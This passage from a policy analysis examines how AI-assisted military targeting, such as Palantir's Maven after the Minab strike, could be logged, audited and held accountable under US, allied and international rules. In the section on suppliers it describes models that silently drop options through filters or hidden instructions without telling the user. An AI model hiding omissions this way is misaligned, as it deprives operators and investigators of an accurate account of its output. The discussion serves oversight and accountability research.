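The memorandum does not mention logs or audit trails, but it requires AI systems to be controllable. This means officials can monitor how a system operates and correct it, which would be difficult without some kind of log. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but that passage concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not mistaken strikes. A classified annex was due within 90 days. If the annex requires logs, the public can't check whether anyone complies. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable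 in court, and Kane and Chaudhry note that it names no office to make sure the systems are reliable and provides no money for that work.

### NATO, Britain, the 2023 declaration and the EU

Four other texts matter to America's allies: NATO's AI strategy, the British defence ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and the EU's AI Act.

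| Text | What it asks for | Scope and status |
|---|---|---|
| NATO strategy (2021) | Explainability and traceability, including through reviews of methods and sources | A political commitment by the allies, which NATO kept in its 2024 revision |
| British policy (2022) | Relevant people must appropriately understand systems and their outputs | The ministry's AI-enabled systems; a 2024 directive, JSP 936, adds rules for its staff |
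| Political declaration (2023) | Methods, data sources and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit | More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Automatic logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months | Binding law, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

The declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons, according to an official account on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force Reserve unit. A system like Maven therefore falls within its scope.

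The EU's law is the most precise about logs but exempts the armed forces. The exemption depends on how a customer uses the system, so a supplier that sells similar software to the police may have to build in logging anyway. An army could buy that feature cheaply, but it would need to keep the logs for far longer than six months because some errors surface late.

None of these texts gives an outsider the right to see the records of a particular strike.

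### What a commander must verify

The law of armed conflict does not require a log. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take constant care to spare civilians. If it is unclear whether a place such as a school is in military use, they must presume that it is not. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security describes the duty to verify as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined.

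What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so the duty is lighter for a launcher that will leave in ten minutes than for a building that has been on a list for years. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the Minab strike with this standard, because the target was a fixed site and the school was visible in unclassified satellite images. US doctrine also expects targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources, not just accept a database label. A legal review that starts from the same outdated label will not find the error.

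The record is evidence of what the staff checked and what else they could have checked in the time they had. Even a full record does not prove that the commander met the duty, and a commander can meet the duty without keeping any record.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in the opening observations of its report on military decision software, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, that humans must make the legal judgements. It considers relying solely on one system's output unlikely to satisfy the law, and recommends designs that let users check the output against another source. Maven may draw on 179 data sources, but its recommendation is still one system's output. An officer who follows its provenance links without leaving the software may therefore not have made the kind of independent check the ICRC has in mind.

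After a strike, states have to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, even before anyone has confirmed them. A strike can break the law without being a war crime. The International Criminal Court's rules generally require intent and knowledge for a war crime, so Just Security expects that a mistake based on old data would not qualify.

It considers dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to carry it out. The offence applies only to service members, so it would not cover a civilian analyst at an intelligence agency or an engineer at a software company.

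### What the supplier can see

The armed force may never have held some of the records an investigator needs. Palantir's public documentation for Foundry, its commercial data platform, describes audit logs of what users do and a tool that traces a dataset back to its sources. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, describes an option to save every request and answer in full, but the customer has to switch it on. The documents don't show which of these tools the Pentagon uses in Maven or how long it keeps the resulting records.

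A customer who saves every request and answer still can't see what happened between them. An officer might ask for five ways to stop a convoy and get three. The model may have found only three, a filter may have removed two, or the supplier's hidden instructions may rule out certain tactics. The customer's log would look the same in each case. An outright refusal is less dangerous because the officer knows that something is missing.

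*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* calls this problem "audit asymmetry". It also warns of "version drift", in which a supplier updates the model, its filters or the conditions of access. Even an improvement can change which mistakes the system makes. The customer can detect some changes by sending the same few hundred questions every day and comparing the answers, but this won't reveal why the answers changed.

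NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It does not define "materially", so a supplier could consider a small change to a filter too minor to report. It also does not require suppliers to explain refusals.

The Pentagon has mostly responded to suppliers' restrictions with contract terms and pressure. The January strategy requires new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", Defense One reports. When Anthropic insisted on its restrictions, the defence secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. These measures may help determine who sets the restrictions, but they don't help an investigator find out why a model left something out. A contract would have to require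 the supplier to give a reason code for each refusal or filtered answer, keep its own logs, and open them to investigators with security clearance to make that possible.

Old models also have to remain available. Stan reports that Palantir's technology chief said replacing Anthropic's model had no operational impact. Even if that is true, someone investigating a strike from the spring may need to rerun the earlier model, and a company that has since lost the contract has little reason to help unless the contract requires it to.

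### A log that belongs to the state

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty*, a March 2026 paper, proposes putting a layer of state-owned software between the suppliers' models and the staff. This layer chooses which model gets each task, converts all answers into one format, and applies the state's own limits. It also logs the model's version, the instructions, any rules the answer triggered, what people changed, and the outcome. If a supplier withdraws its model, the state can substitute another, and the log continues in the same format. The design also includes a fallback for when no suitable model is available.

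This would solve some of the practical problems. The state would no longer have to ask a supplier for the basic log, and it could send the same question to two models. If only one refused, that would suggest the cause was that model or its filters. But neither the log nor the comparison would show exactly why it refused.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty* describes its argument as conceptual and reports no trials of its design. It also withholds the details of the proprietary method behind the design, so outsiders can't examine how the audit layer would work. A log that the state fully controls doesn't protect someone who suspects the state itself, unless an independent body holds the digests and has a right to read the entries.

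### Palantir's emphasis on civilian protection

In November 2026 Palantir was emphasising civilian protection. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked this to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may investigate its government contracts. *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the company has hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator. Tester describes his role as advisory and "not lobbying".

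The claim may be true despite the commercial motive behind it. The changes that CENTCOM, the Pentagon and Palantir made to Maven after Minab are sensible, and some may already have kept civilian sites off target lists. But there is little public evidence either way. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's first models reduced civilian harm in Somalia, and those models are too old for the finding to show much about the current system.

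An independent team could get better evidence with a fairly simple test. It could run the software on several hundred old target entries, including some for buildings that have since become schools or clinics, and count how many of those the software flags and how many others it flags by mistake. The team should choose the entries itself and keep them from the company, which could otherwise tune the software to pass. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon seems to have published such a test.

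### Secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to keep logs secret. A full log could reveal an informant, the range of a sensor, or the signs the software uses to flag a building as suspicious. It would also put all of this in one place for a spy to steal. A force can reduce that risk by storing the names of sources separately and giving most users only the parts of the log they need.

Digests weaken the secrecy argument against independent inspection, because a court or a parliamentary committee can hold them without reading the entries. If each entry includes random digits, nobody can work out its contents by testing guesses against the digest. Years later, an inspector with clearance can read the log and use the digest to confirm that it is the original. The inspector still needs a legal right of access, because the digest doesn't oblige the force to hand over the log.

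### Blame

A log records who pressed the button, often a fairly junior officer. It may not mention the general who demanded 1,000 targets for the first day or the official who cut the number of reviewers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. The law could have the same effect. According to Just Security, a prosecution for dereliction is possible if investigators can tie the failure to update the data to a specific person. The person named in the log entry is the easiest to identify.

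Abolishing the log would not protect junior staff, since their superiors' account might then be the only one. Extending it to cover their superiors' decisions would help more. It would then record who set the number of targets, who decided how many people would review them, and who waived a check. If CNN's sources are right that senior commanders bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike, a record of those decisions would direct attention to the commanders rather than the analysts.

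### Audits that nobody can read

A commander can read a secret audit and may benefit from it. The public hears only the announced result, and how much that result tells them depends on how often the auditors clear faulty processes. Suppose someone thinks a targeting process is equally likely to be sound or faulty, then hears that an internal audit found no fault. If the auditors clear every sound process but also 90% of faulty ones, the probability that the process is sound rises from 50% to only about 53%. If they clear just 20% of faulty ones, it rises to about 83%. People need to see some past findings, including ones that embarrassed the force, to judge how reliably the auditors catch faults.

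Inspectors with security clearance can read everything and publish only their conclusions. This works if they don't answer to the people they inspect. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration has fired inspectors general, who audit government departments from within, and in 2025 ended a programme to reduce civilian harm. Congressional committees can also obtain classified records, and the new majorities may be more willing to demand them. The committees' inquiries could be partisan, but members of the other party would see the same documents and could object to a selective summary.

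*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule automatically requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account, even after grave civilian harm. Maven became a "program of record" in March, a status meant to secure its funding. Suspending all of Maven during a war could also do harm if rushed staff had to fall back on older tools that lack its newer checks. A narrower rule would suspend its use only for the kind of target involved, such as buildings with no recent confirmation of their use, until an independent inspector had examined the records.
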